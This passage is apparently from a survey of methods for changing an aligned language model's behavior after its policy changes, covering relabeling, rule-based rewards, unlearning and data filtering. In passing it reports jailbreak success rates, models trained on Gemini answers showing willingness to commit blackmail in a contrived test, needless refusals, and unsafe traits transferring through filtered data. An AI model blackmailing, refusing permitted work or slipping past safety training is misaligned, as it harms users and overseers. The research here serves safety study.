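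The retain group can also preserve behavior the developer wants to change. If both answers comply with the new policy, Sen Sharma and colleagues see no new preference to learn and keep the old behavior. If the new policy merely permits the assistant to discuss anxiety, a refusal still breaks no rule, so the old refusals all go into the retain group and TRACE trains the model to keep refusing. To change the behavior, the developer has to write into the policy that a needless refusal is a violation.

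### Losses and weights

Each group has its own loss. Using $g(y)$ again for an answer's gain in log probability since the reference model, which here is the old aligned model, the losses are

$$\ell_{\text{invert}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(g(y_l)-g(y_w))\big)$$

$$\ell_{\text{punish}}=-\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,g(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,g(y_l)\big)$$

$$\ell_{\text{retain}}=D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\right]$$

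where $y_w$ and $y_l$ are still the *old* winner and loser. The first formula is the DPO loss with the answers swapped. The second comes from negative preference optimization, an unlearning method, and pushes both answers' probabilities down. The third penalizes any change in the model's predictions on retained pairs.

Making a model less likely to give two bad answers doesn't teach it a good one. TRACE therefore has an optional step in which a person or another model writes a corrected answer, and training then favors it over the previously preferred answer.

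TRACE also weights the conflicting pairs by how much each should help. It first assembles a small batch of pairs that represents the new policy and computes the gradient of the preference loss on it, $g_J$, which shows how the weights should change overall. It then computes the gradient $g_i$ of each conflicting pair's own loss. The pair's weight is their dot product:

$$w_i=\max\big(0,\;g_J\cdot g_i\big)$$

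If the target gradient is (1, 0), a pair with gradient (0.8, 0.6) gets a weight of 0.8, and one with gradient (−0.6, 0.8) gets zero. TRACE rescales the weights to sum to one and minimizes the weighted losses plus a multiple of the retain loss. The first version kept negative weights, which reverse the loss, so training would have made some forbidden answers more likely.

The weights are rough estimates because the underlying theory requires the inverse of a huge matrix of second derivatives, which Sen Sharma and colleagues replace with a constant. The batch that represents the new policy is also flawed. A punished pair has no compliant answer, so the algorithm picks one at random from the whole dataset. It may therefore treat a refusal to help with tax fraud as the right answer to a question about homeopathy.

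### How close does TRACE come to full retraining?

The first version measured how often models complied with the new policy on a synthetic test set. TRACE reached 70.2%, compared with 54.7% for U2A, an unlearning baseline, and 100% for full retraining. In the 2026 results, released as *TRACE* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026), TRACE again scores 70.2% but a retrained model scores 73.8%, which narrows the gap from about 30 points to 3.6. The earlier 100% was probably a reference point rather than a measured score.

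Even 73.8% is not what fresh human annotation would give, because the retrained model also learned from GPT-4o's labels. The 2026 results include a weaker baseline too, ordinary DPO on relabeled pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, the public dataset behind the anxiety example:

| Model | Pairs | Plain relabeling | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 | 35.9% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20,000 | 52.2% | 70.7% |
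| Gemma-2-9B | 5,000 | 37.1% | 54.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20,000 | 53.9% | 71.8% |

TRACE did better with 5,000 pairs than plain relabeling did with 20,000. But the two DPO baselines, which both use the judge's labels, are about 20 points apart, so TRACE's measured advantage depends largely on which baseline it is compared with.

Removing parts of the method shows what each contributes. On Llama with 20,000 pairs, agreement fell from 70.7% to 62.8% without the weights, and to 58.1% when TRACE skipped the sorting and suppressed all old answers. Without the retain loss, agreement rose slightly to 71.5%, but the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped from 70.2% to 64.1%.

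Sen Sharma and colleagues' human evaluation doesn't support their conclusion, in the first version of the paper, that TRACE nearly matches full retraining. Annotators preferred the retrained model to TRACE in 68.2% of comparisons on PKU-SafeRLHF and 74.6% on the synthetic data. The description of the test is also inconsistent, because it says TRACE moved a model from the new policy back to the old one, yet the annotators picked the answer that best followed the new policy.

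The project page for the 2026 version lists only each method's win rate over U2A, which is 81.8% for TRACE and 87.1% for the retrained model. It wrongly describes the 81.8% as the share of the gap between U2A and retraining that TRACE closes. The two win rates also make the methods look closer than they are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they imply that annotators would prefer the retrained model to TRACE 60% of the time, but the figure in the direct comparison was 68.2%.

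The gap is wider when someone tries to trick the model. Harmful requests hidden in a fictional story succeeded 27.3% of the time against TRACE and 11.3% against the retrained model. Requests that told the model not to refuse succeeded 19.7% and 12.8% of the time, respectively. TRACE provides much of the benefit of retraining with fewer resources, and it follows the policy clearly better than U2A does. But for rules that protect people from serious harm, a developer has good reason to do the full retraining.

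### When the judge is wrong

To see how errors by the judge affect the result, Sen Sharma and colleagues deliberately flipped some of its labels:

| Labels flipped | Retrained model | TRACE | U2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 70.2% | 55.8% |
| 10% | 69.9% | 67.4% | 55.3% |
| 20% | 62.4% | 61.5% | 54.7% |

TRACE's performance falls gradually as more labels are wrong, and with a fifth of them wrong it still beats U2A with correct labels. But a real judge's mistakes are rarely random. GPT-4o both sorted the pairs and scored the trained models, so a consistent error in applying the policy would affect both training and testing. If GPT-4o wrongly labeled every breathing exercise as forbidden medical advice, TRACE would train the anxiety assistant to stop suggesting them, and GPT-4o would score that as better compliance. Only a person who reads the policy independently is likely to notice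 the error.

Errors also matter more when the rule change is small. Suppose a developer has 20,000 pairs, the new policy affects 1,000 of them, and the judge misjudges 10% of old winners. It finds 900 of the conflicts but also flags 1,900 of the 19,000 unaffected pairs, so about two thirds of the flagged pairs are mistakes. The 100 conflicts it misses go into the retain group, where they reinforce the old behavior. A developer who has changed one rule should therefore send the judge only the pairs on that subject.

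### Writing the rules into the reward

Relabeling produces another fixed dataset, which the next policy change will make outdated. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem at OpenAI, where safety labels went out of date as guidelines changed, and correcting them meant more slow, expensive labeling. Unclear instructions also caused errors. Some annotators favored answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped people elsewhere.

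Their alternative applies the rules while the model trains:

1. Researchers break the policy into simple yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language".
2. They write rules that rank combinations of these statements for each kind of request. For a request the model should decline, a brief, polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and giving the forbidden content ranks last.
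3. During reinforcement learning, a grader model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true of an answer.
4. The system adds these estimates, each multiplied by a weight $w_i$, to the score from an ordinary reward model:

$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{RM}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

The researchers fitted the weights on synthetic answers so that a better-ranked answer would score at least one point more than a worse one. The fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop. The method needed only 518 hand-labeled answers, which they used to refine the grader's instructions.

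Human evaluators compared three models of about GPT-4's size:

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests answered | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-trained model scored 97.1 and the human-label model 91.7, but the gap reflects the weakness of the human-label model more than the strength of the rules, since the model with no safety data scored 95.8. On unsafe prompts from WildChat, the human-label model was safer, at 99.8% against 96.0% for the rule-trained model.

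A developer who relabels old data can get each label right under the new rules and still train a model to follow the wrong rule. An early version of the human-label model refused every safe request in the test, although safety labels made up only about 1% of the reward model's data. Annotators had generally followed their instructions, but only a third of the examples for safe requests included a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The team fixed the problem by adding examples of bad refusals by hand.

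Mu and colleagues also tested adding the rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety labels. The share of the resulting model's refusals that had the style required by the new policy rose from zero to 75.2%. The paper also reports safer answers and about 10 points fewer needless refusals, but its appendix seems to swap the columns for these two measures, so the larger gain may have been in safety. A developer can therefore correct an old reward model without discarding it, as long as the rules cover what has changed, since the score still depends on the old preferences for everything else.

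The main constraint is the quality of the grader. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time, and the smallest only 43.8%. Mu and colleagues also expect the method to work less well on subjective tasks such as essay writing, because the qualities of a good essay are hard to reduce to a checklist.

### Teaching the policy to the model

Rule-based rewards keep the policy outside the model. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 and used for its o1 and o3 models, trains the model to reason about the policy before it answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, summarize the procedure:

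1. Add the relevant part of the policy to a prompt, with an instruction to consult it.
2. Record the reasoning and answer that a reasoning model writes.
3. Have a judge with access to the policy discard examples with unsafe answers.
4. Remove the policy from the prompt and run SFT on what is left, so the model learns to apply the policy from memory.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using rewards that also depend on the policy.

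No person has to write or label these examples one by one, but a change in the text still means new training:

| Part | Rule-based rewards | Deliberative alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Judge or grader | Revise the affected statements and rankings, then check them against hand-labeled answers | Give it the new text |
| Generated data | Write new synthetic answers for the affected requests and refit the weights | Write new reasoning and answers, then filter them again |
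| Model | Repeat SFT and reinforcement learning | Repeat SFT and reinforcement learning |
| What can stay | Helpfulness data and the reward model trained on it | Prompts, and their categories if these haven't changed |

Old examples are riskier to leave in the training data with deliberative alignment. An ordinary outdated demonstration shows only a refusal, but these examples also include reasoning about the withdrawn rule and why it applies.

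### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI has made this kind of rule change in its own products. Its models up to o3 learned to either answer fully or refuse based on the user's apparent intent, which made their behavior depend on wording. When Yuan and colleagues asked o3 a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, it answered in full, but it refused when they asked for the same information in more suspicious-sounding words.

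For GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. Previously, the model was supposed to refuse anything that came too close to advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Now the decision depends on whether the answer itself would make harm materially easier. For example, the model may describe common methods of car theft in general terms but may not give usable instructions. It should still decline if a user states an intention to cause harm.

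The reward changed with the policy. The old one depended on whether the model had correctly refused. The new one multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

$$r=h\times s$$

Here $s$ measures how well the answer complies with the policy, and $h$ measures how helpful it is. An answer can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. Some invented scores for a risky request show the effect:

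| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| General overview within the policy | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

If the old policy classed this request as harmful, both refusals would have been correct and the overview would have been a mistake.

OpenAI also changed the demonstrations, which now include direct answers, limited answers that stay within the policy, and refusals with alternatives. Without examples of limited answers, the model might rarely produce any for reinforcement learning to reward.

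Yuan and colleagues tested the change in two ways. They trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and they compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. For 2,000 real prompts related to illicit behavior, human reviewers rated the answers' safety and chose the more helpful one, with ties allowed:

| Comparison | Share rated safe, old and new training | Share chosen as more helpful, old and new training |
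|---|---|---|
| Matched models | 87% and 90% | 30% and 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% and 90% | 32% and 56% |

On a larger set of about 9,000 prompts, an automatic grader rated GPT-5 Thinking safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and by 10 points on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also milder. On questions about dangerous biology, 14.7% of them could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The matched models showed one small decline, in safety on malicious requests about wrongdoing.

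The matched pair is better evidence than the comparison between o3 and GPT-5, because those two models differ in much more than their safety training. The human ratings are especially useful because the reviewers never saw OpenAI's policy, so they weren't simply rewarding agreement with it. But the policy, the demonstrations and the reward all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. Each version was also trained by one method alone, so the experiment shows that rebuilding the safety stage under new rules works, but not how well the same training would convert a model that had already learned to refuse.

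### The new Model Spec

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five broad values. They ask a model to be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's agency, and show care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The update also revises the order in which instructions take priority, adds guidance on using context such as earlier conversations, and changes some defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It drops most of the old style rules, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

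The changes may be smaller in practice than the new layout suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two texts similar in philosophy and practice. He objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. That matters for any method that generates training data from the text, because the judge most needs guidance on those cases.

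Publishing new rules doesn't update the models. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that OpenAI acknowledged its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec and said it is exploring new ways to train them.

The retired style rules would be hard for TRACE to handle. If annotators preferred an answer only because it followed a formatting rule that no longer exists, both answers now comply with the current rules, so TRACE keeps the old style. The developer would have to find and remove those labels.

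Broad values also make the judge's task harder, because it is easier to check whether an answer contains an apology than whether it shows care. Mu and colleagues chose narrow statements for this reason, and criticized earlier methods whose general principles left the judge too much discretion. A Spec that relies on values may suit new situations better, but two judges could read it differently, and their disagreements would end up in the training data.

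### Adjusting a model without full retraining

A developer may want a faster remedy than another round of SFT and reinforcement learning. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, start with an old model and a version that has already had some training toward the new goal. For each token, they blend the two models' logits, the raw scores that become probabilities:

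$$\text{softmax}\big[\lambda\,h_{\text{new}}+(1-\lambda)\,h_{\text{old}}\big]$$

The blend is the old model at $\lambda=0$ and the new one at $\lambda=1$. Values above 1 exaggerate the difference between them. The blend approximates the model that training would have produced with a KL penalty of $\beta/\lambda$ instead of $\beta$. If the approximation held exactly, $\lambda=2$ would make the anxiety model trained with $\beta=1$ help 36% of the time instead of 7%, with no new labels.

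Running two models roughly doubles the time and memory needed for each answer, so Zhu and colleagues offer two less demanding versions. The first trains a single model to imitate the blend. They applied it to a small reasoning model whose answers were too long. For the new model, they used another developer's version that gives shorter answers. After they repeated this training, the small model's answers were 55% shorter and about as accurate as the original's on three mathematics tests. One more round shortened them by 60%, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 30% to 15%.

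The second version adds one trainable layer to the model and keeps the old and new paths side by side, so the developer can change $\lambda$ after training. With Qwen2.5-7B, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 2 increased the win rate on a test of single answers from 5% to 31%, but the score for follow-up answers in a conversation fell from 7.0 to 5.6 out of 10. This version also uses extra memory and slows the model down.

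Neither version can add a norm that both models lack, so the developer still has to train the new model first. The single setting $\lambda$ also adjusts every difference between the models at once. If the new anxiety model helps more but asks less often whether someone is in danger, a higher $\lambda$ strengthens both changes. The experiments tested reasoning length and general helpfulness, but not the reversal of a rule.

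Another approach changes the model's internal activations as it generates text. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses this to make refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests the model refuses. That would suit a policy that changes how a model should refuse, but the anxiety assistant has to change which requests it refuses.

The simplest option is to put the new policy in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. This takes effect immediately and is easy to undo, but the model may not follow the policy. *Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) tested this with content moderation. Two open models labeled 500 health claims and 500 social media posts as "remove" or "allow", first with no policy and then with looser and stricter ones. The looser policies reversed 51–80% of the models' earlier removals, and the stricter ones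 reversed 10–67% of their earlier approvals. The paper treats the decisions that did not change as resistance from earlier training.

That overstates the resistance, because their calculation treats *every* earlier decision as a conflict with the new policy. A stricter hate speech policy still allows harmless posts, so a model is right to leave them up. The error also affects their finding that fine-tuning often makes resistance worse. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 1,500 examples of the stricter policy, its measured success fell from 48% to 21%. Yet of the posts it had previously allowed, it now removed 75% of the hateful ones, 79% of the offensive ones, and only 5% of the rest, which is close to what the policy requires. These percentages are rough, since they imply that only about 28 of the posts were hateful or offensive.

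A fairer test would use only cases where the old and new policies require different answers. For the anxiety assistant, these are everyday questions it used to refuse and should now answer, asked with the new policy in the prompt.

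## Can old demonstrations be removed, before or after training?

Relabeling and rule-based rewards change what a model learns from old material, but a developer may prefer to remove it entirely. It could delete the old refusals about anxiety and retrain, or train the finished model further to undo their influence. Researchers call much of this work "unlearning", a word they use for several different aims.

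### Records, knowledge and dispositions

If a user withdraws permission for a developer to train on their conversations, the developer has to delete a record. The deletion succeeds if the model is indistinguishable from one that never trained on that record. A developer that doesn't want a model to know how to make a weapon has to remove knowledge, wherever in the data the model learned it. The developer of the anxiety assistant has to change a disposition, which is how the model tends to behave.

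Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the word "unlearning" only for deleting records. They point out that researchers borrow tests from papers with different aims, so a model can score well for not disclosing something even if nobody has compared it with a retrained model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) makes a related distinction between removing the influence of training data and suppressing outputs. Developers often want to suppress a pattern that is spread across the data and that no single record contains.

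Deleting demonstrations of a withdrawn norm is neither necessary nor sufficient to stop a model from following it. The assistant can still know that chatbots once refused to discuss anxiety, as long as it stops refusing. And a model trained without those refusals may still refuse, because it was trained on similar refusals about grief or medication.

Facts and dispositions also seem to respond differently to training. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites evidence that post-training leaves the places where a model stores facts largely unchanged but substantially changes the internal direction associated with refusal, which suggests that refusals are easier to change than facts. But training can change a behavior without removing the mechanism behind it. The paper also cites a study of DPO against toxic language, in which the parts of the model that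 promote toxic text largely remained and the model had learned to bypass them.

### Pushing an answer's probability down

The simplest way to unlearn a demonstration is to reverse SFT. Gradient ascent takes the answers to be forgotten, called the forget set, and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{forget}}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

This is the SFT loss with its sign flipped, so training makes the answers less likely. But the loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as an answer's probability approaches zero.

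In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed with a simple classifier that the updates stay about the same size even after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answer. These needless updates damage the model's other answers, which depend on the same weights. In their experiments, a language model's usefulness quickly fell to zero and it began to write gibberish.

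Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), is DPO without a preferred answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{forget}}}\left[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,g(y)\big)\right]$$

As in DPO, $g(y)$ is the answer's gain in log probability since the reference model. NPO's update for each answer is the gradient ascent update multiplied by

$$W(y)=\frac{2}{1+e^{-\beta g(y)}}$$

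This weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta=1$, it is 0.18 when the answer has a tenth of its original probability, and 0.002 at a thousandth. With $\beta=0.1$, the weights are 0.89 and 0.67, so a small $\beta$ makes NPO behave much like gradient ascent. In a simplified setting, Zhang and colleagues proved that the model's distance from its starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

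The researchers tested the methods on TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. Llama-2-7B first learned about all the authors and then had to forget some of them. The goal was to match a model trained only on the others. A method passed if a statistical test found no significant difference between the two models (p > 0.05). When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors was the only method that passed while largely preserving the model's usefulness. After tuning, the combination also passed at 50% and 90%. Passing is a fairly weak standard, because a test can miss a real difference.

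The unlearned model answered questions about the forgotten authors with fluent but false details. That is acceptable on TOFU, since a model that never saw an author would have to guess. But when a norm is withdrawn, the model usually needs to learn a particular new behavior, which the NPO loss does not specify.

Suppose the assistant refuses to answer questions about anxiety 90% of the time, and gives vague sympathy 8% of the time, reckless advice 1.5% and practical help 0.5%. If unlearning eliminates the refusals and the other answers grow in proportion, the assistant will give vague sympathy 80% of the time, reckless advice 15% and practical help only 5%. Sen Sharma and colleagues call the unlearning method NPO a sledgehammer for policy changes.

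*RepSelect* (2026) uses a better-controlled data setup in a test of removing sycophancy. The forget set contains 250 flattering answers, and the retain set contains normal answers to the same 250 prompts. Training can then suppress the flattery while protecting the model's ability to answer. The developer of the anxiety assistant could do the same by pairing each refusal with a helpful answer. But the developer would then have everything needed for DPO, which is more direct.

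### Choosing which answers to unlearn

The effect of unlearning bad answers depends on which ones are unlearned. In *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how unlearning each of 150 random groups of 32 bad answers affected Llama 2. Unlearning some groups made the model match human preferences better, while unlearning others made it match them worse.

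Their method, Unlearning to Align (U2A), estimates each answer's effect in advance. Let $J$ be the model's average reward and $\ell_i$ the log probability of bad answer $i$. Unlearning the answer with weight $\omega_i$ changes the reward by approximately

$$\Delta J\approx-\frac{\omega_i}{2}\,\nabla J\cdot\nabla\ell_i$$

if the penalty for moving the model's weights has a coefficient of 1. The dot product is negative when making the answer more likely would lower the reward, so unlearning it should help. U2A repeatedly adds the most promising answers to the forget set, adjusts their weights and unlearns them. An extra penalty, proportional to the sum of the square roots of the weights, keeps the set small.

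The table shows average rewards on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Higher is better:

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −20.4 | −19.8 |
| Retrained without the bad answers | −18.2 | −17.9 |
| Gradient ascent on all bad answers | −19.1 | −18.0 |
| Gradient ascent with U2A | −16.0 | −7.6 |
| NPO on all bad answers | −20.0 | −18.0 |
| NPO with U2A | −19.6 | −13.8 |

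Gradient ascent with U2A beat retraining on both models. When the aim is to change a disposition, a model can do better than one retrained without the bad examples, because it can also learn to avoid what they contain. Retraining would be the ideal if the aim were to delete records.

Some of the gain may have come with a loss of fluency. Llama 3's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 7.6 to 17.9 under gradient ascent with U2A, compared with 10.4 after retraining. On UltraFeedback, a general helpfulness dataset, the same method got a higher reward than DPO with Llama 3 (1.1 against −0.3) but a lower one with Llama 2 (−7.2 against −6.7).

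U2A also had no clear advantage over DPO or PPO with Llama 2 on SafeRLHF. Feng and colleagues explain that a model has to learn what to generate as well as what to avoid. U2A improved further when they added preferred answers.

To use U2A, a developer with legacy data also needs a reward model that already reflects the new norm. If the reward model still scores refusals to discuss anxiety above helpful answers, U2A will select the helpful answers for unlearning.

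### Removed or only hidden?

A model that no longer gives an answer may still contain what it needs to produce that answer. *K-Bench* (2026) notes this risk for methods that alter a model's inputs, activations or reasoning as it runs, without changing its weights. These methods preserve general ability but may suppress an output without changing the underlying representation. Methods that change the weights can have the same problem.

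In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights. They used facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. After unlearning a set of these facts, they retrained the model on some of them and checked whether it could recall the rest. If the other facts came back, they must still have been in the weights.

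For facts from pretraining, all three unlearning methods tested mostly hid the information. The models regained at least 88% of the accuracy they would have had without unlearning. Accuracy often came back even when the researchers didn't try to protect the models' other abilities, so the need to preserve those abilities doesn't explain the failure.

The results were different for facts learned in fine-tuning, which is how a model learns from demonstrations. Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays and then tried to make it unlearn them. With two of the three methods, the model regained less than 35% of its accuracy. That is close to no recovery, because a model that had never seen the birthdays scored 31% on the same multiple-choice test. The test can also detect hidden birthdays, since accuracy rose from 35% to 83% for a model built to hide them.

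This result is encouraging for developers who want to undo SFT, but it comes from a single dataset of isolated facts. A birthday appears nowhere else in a model's training, whereas refusals and cautious medical advice are common on the web and in other demonstrations.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that even perfect behavior after unlearning may not mean a model has fully lost the unlearned ability. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they later trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

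A new model with random weights, trained to copy the same outputs, was instead about as slow to learn Korean as the English-only model. Distillation, which means training one model to imitate another, here passed on the teacher's behavior without its hidden ability. It also worked when the teacher had been through ordinary unlearning, though its success depended on how well that unlearning had worked.

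Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ here sets its scale, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. A higher $\alpha$ made relearning slower but the repair more expensive. At the strongest settings, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

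Those figures come from models with about 100 million parameters and from skills that are easy to separate, such as languages or types of arithmetic. In a more realistic test with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the method slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered the MMLU score by about 5 points. Other methods showed a similar trade-off between the two. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled on too little text, only 0.015% as much as the original pretraining used.

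Hidden traces matter more when the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge than when it is to remove an assistant's old refusals. Some people have a reason to extract the knowledge, but hardly anyone will try to restore the refusals. The main risk with refusals is that later training will accidentally bring them back, similar to the rebound in Ji and colleagues' experiments on elasticity. The developer can therefore accept some hidden traces of refusals if the refusals don't return under the kinds of training it plans.

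### Why dropping bad demonstrations can fail

If a developer deletes the refusals before SFT, the model never learns them. This works if the developer knows exactly which examples to delete, but with real legacy data, nobody has a list of the examples that cause a trait. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) added examples of unwanted traits to SFT and DPO data, so removing every added example would just restore the original dataset. The paper tested a finer filter that removes individual tokens, and found it less reliable for broad traits than other remedies, such as changing the reward.

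Google DeepMind's study of SFT filters (2026) examined this harder case. The researchers wanted to know why Gemini models had three traits:

- disbelief that the year is 2026, when asked to summarize documents from that year
- willingness to commit blackmail in a highly contrived test
- negative emotion after a user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong

The researchers took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and collected several sets of answers. One set was the original answers, which came from two other open models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote another set. They then trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash separately on each set, so only the answers differed between runs.

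The model doubted the date and was willing to commit blackmail when trained on Gemini's answers, but did neither when trained on Olmo's. Across the three single-teacher sets, teachers that showed more of these traits had students that also showed more of them. Negative emotion depended more on the prompts than on which teacher wrote the answers.

The team then looked for the examples responsible. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, the answer from Gemini or Olmo mentioned a date. The researchers treated these prompts in four ways:

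| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other 9,266 | Does the model doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| From Gemini | From Olmo | Yes |
| From Olmo | From Gemini | No |
| Dropped | From Gemini | Yes, almost as much as before |
| Dropped | From Olmo | No |

Replacing 7% of the answers removed the trait, but deleting the same examples had almost no effect. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 roleplay prompts. It was also easier to trigger, as using Gemini's answers for 89 prompts involving refusals and Olmo's for the rest was enough to increase it.

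A plausible reason for the difference is that after deletion the model still generalizes from similar examples, while replacement trains it on the desired behavior. If the developer of the anxiety assistant deletes its refusals about anxiety, the model can still learn to treat the topic cautiously from the remaining refusals about insomnia and medication. A few hundred helpful answers about anxiety would directly contradict that pattern.

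### Which explanations survive?

The researchers began with seven possible explanations for why filtering fails. Their experiments count against several of them:

| Explanation | How the trait would survive filtering | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | The filter misses weak versions of the trait | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Unrelated answers carry a hidden signal that works when teacher and student start from the same weights | Unlikely, because these models started from different weights |
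| Persona from pretraining | The model learns that it is Gemini and adopts everything it associates with Gemini | A simple version is unlikely, because the three traits behaved differently |
| Persona from SFT | The remaining answers fit an assistant that has the trait | Still possible, with mild support |
| Gaps in the prompts | SFT doesn't settle how to behave, so pretraining decides | Unlikely for dates and blackmail, possible for emotion |
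| Harmful prompts | Certain prompts cause the trait, whoever answers them | Unlikely for dates and blackmail |
| Pretraining alone | Any SFT data would produce the trait | Unlikely for dates and blackmail |

Random mixtures of answers mildly support the idea that each answer adds a little evidence about the kind of assistant the model should be. As the share from Gemini grew, doubt about the date increased smoothly, as it would if this idea were right. But weak examples that slipped past the filter could produce the same increase.

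The case against subliminal learning applies only to the form that requires shared starting weights. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), training data written by a Gemma model passed on the model's attitudes to GPT-4.1, a model from another company, even after the data was filtered in several ways. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) adds that this sort of transfer can survive even when the whole dataset is paraphrased. Some hidden signal could therefore still have played a part in Gemini's case.

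Stricter filtering can help. *A balloon effect* (2026) studied preferences that pass from teacher to student through lists of numbers. The researchers prevented the teachers from using certain features of the lists, such as particular patterns. Banning four features left 64% of the preference transfer, and banning fourteen left 26%, though the second estimate is uncertain enough that the transfer may have been removed completely. But number lists are much simpler than conversations, and a developer would struggle to name fourteen features that distinguish an overcautious assistant's writing.

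A single training run can also make a filter look better or worse than it is. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), an extra check by a language model removed one of 1,200 examples. Average transfer of the unsafe behavior rose from 35.5% to 41.8%, and in one of the three runs it rose from 8.8% to 27.8%. Deleting one example is unlikely to have caused such a large increase, so most of it was probably random variation.

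A control run on neutral data is useful too, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data is harmless. Without one, a developer might blame leftover examples for a change that any further training would have caused.

The Google DeepMind team calls its work informal and still doesn't know which properties of the answers carry the traits. It also tested replacement on Olmo's prompts rather than on Gemini's much larger mixture. The study is strong evidence that deletion can fail, but weaker evidence that replacing 7% of the answers would be enough elsewhere.

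### Filtering the pretraining corpus

The old norm may also come from pretraining data, where deletion has worked most clearly for factual knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. They flagged suspicious documents with a keyword list, then used a small classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

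The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed subject but roughly as well as before on everything else. They also resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on that subject, over ten times as much as models with protections added after pretraining. They could still use the information when a prompt supplied it.

Filtering may not work as well for values as it does for facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which models trained on data filtered for toxic text were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts because only a few documents contain them. A disposition doesn't depend on precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from many sources, and the model may need to recognize bad behavior to avoid it. They present this as speculation, but the Gemini results fit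 it well. A model can't infer a missing technical detail from text about other subjects, but it can easily infer how a cautious assistant would respond to a question about anxiety.

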